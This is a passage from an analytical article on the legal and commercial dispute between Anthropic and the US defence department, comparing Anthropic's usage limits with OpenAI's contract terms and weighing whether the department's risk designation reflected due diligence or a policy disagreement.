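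For investors, the valuation is slightly more informative. The injunction didn't cover the section 4713 designation, which the appeals court declined to suspend on 8 April, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The investors who set the June valuation therefore knew that the Pentagon's exclusion was in force. They evidently didn't think it would ruin Anthropic, but they might have paid more without it. They also never had to value the company under Hegseth's full boycott.

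The rehearing decision could provide better evidence, because Anthropic's shares now trade every day, unless investors have already guessed the result.

The September ruling may also raise the risk for other suppliers. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, called the ruling "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of greater uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable, since a contractor can't easily tell when refusing to compromise in negotiations will count as a security risk.

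### The terms OpenAI obtained

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. It said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, but it accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule and relied partly on existing law and its own technical safeguards to enforce them. The table compares what Anthropic wanted with what OpenAI published about its deal, including the surveillance wording it added later:

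| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
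| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot access | In the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI controls |

OpenAI's revised terms on surveillance seem close to what Anthropic had wanted, though a ban on intentional surveillance might not cover data collected by accident. The difference is clearer on weapons, where OpenAI's limit would loosen if the department relaxed its policy on human control and the law allowed this, while Anthropic's would stay the same. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

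The last row of the table counts against the department's argument, because OpenAI kept more technical control over a model in use than Anthropic had. A buyer worried mainly about a supplier's power to alter or withdraw a model should have found OpenAI's arrangement riskier. The department could reply that this power matters only if the supplier's leaders are likely to use it, and that OpenAI's leaders had been more willing to accept its terms. That reply would make the department's decision a judgement about particular leaders.

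### What federal contracts now require

In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every defence department contract for AI services within 180 days, according to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*. The deadline fell on 8 July. Under such a clause, a supplier can't use its own usage policy to forbid lawful uses. Google's agreement for classified networks contains similar wording.

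The rules for civilian agencies are less settled. In March the GSA proposed a clause that would have let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. It would also have barred a model from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, which an "any lawful use" clause alone does not do.

These terms protect a government customer if a developer's leaders change its usage policy. They offer less protection if the developer stops training new models for the government, or if the few employees who can maintain a classified system resign. They can also make staff action at the developer more likely, since the staff letters about military use objected to this kind of contract.

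### Due diligence or a policy disagreement?

The department had good reason to check whether it could rely on Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders had said openly that they would not support certain uses, and a military buyer needs to know that before building a system around Claude. Even Lin accepted that the department could stop buying from Anthropic. If it had done only that, this would have been an ordinary disagreement between a customer and a supplier over terms.

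The order of events suggests that officials chose the penalty before assessing the risk. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February. An outside company's "Due Diligence Preliminary Report" is dated 26 February, and Lin found that it contained no evidence of the risks the department later cited. Michael's memo came on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, not by the official negotiating the contract.

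The department also never told Congress which milder measures it had considered, although section 3252 required it to. It could have kept Claude out of weapons systems, arranged a backup model from another supplier, or let the contract lapse.

The main reason for caution about this reading is that the appeals court's majority accepted that the department was worried about reliability. Both motives were probably present, but on the public evidence the policy disagreement drove the decision, and concern about Anthropic's leaders came mostly from their refusal to give way.

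The memo also omits most of what an investor would ask about governance. Lin's detailed account of it does not mention who would succeed Amodei, how the founders share control, or whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect directors with a different view of military work.
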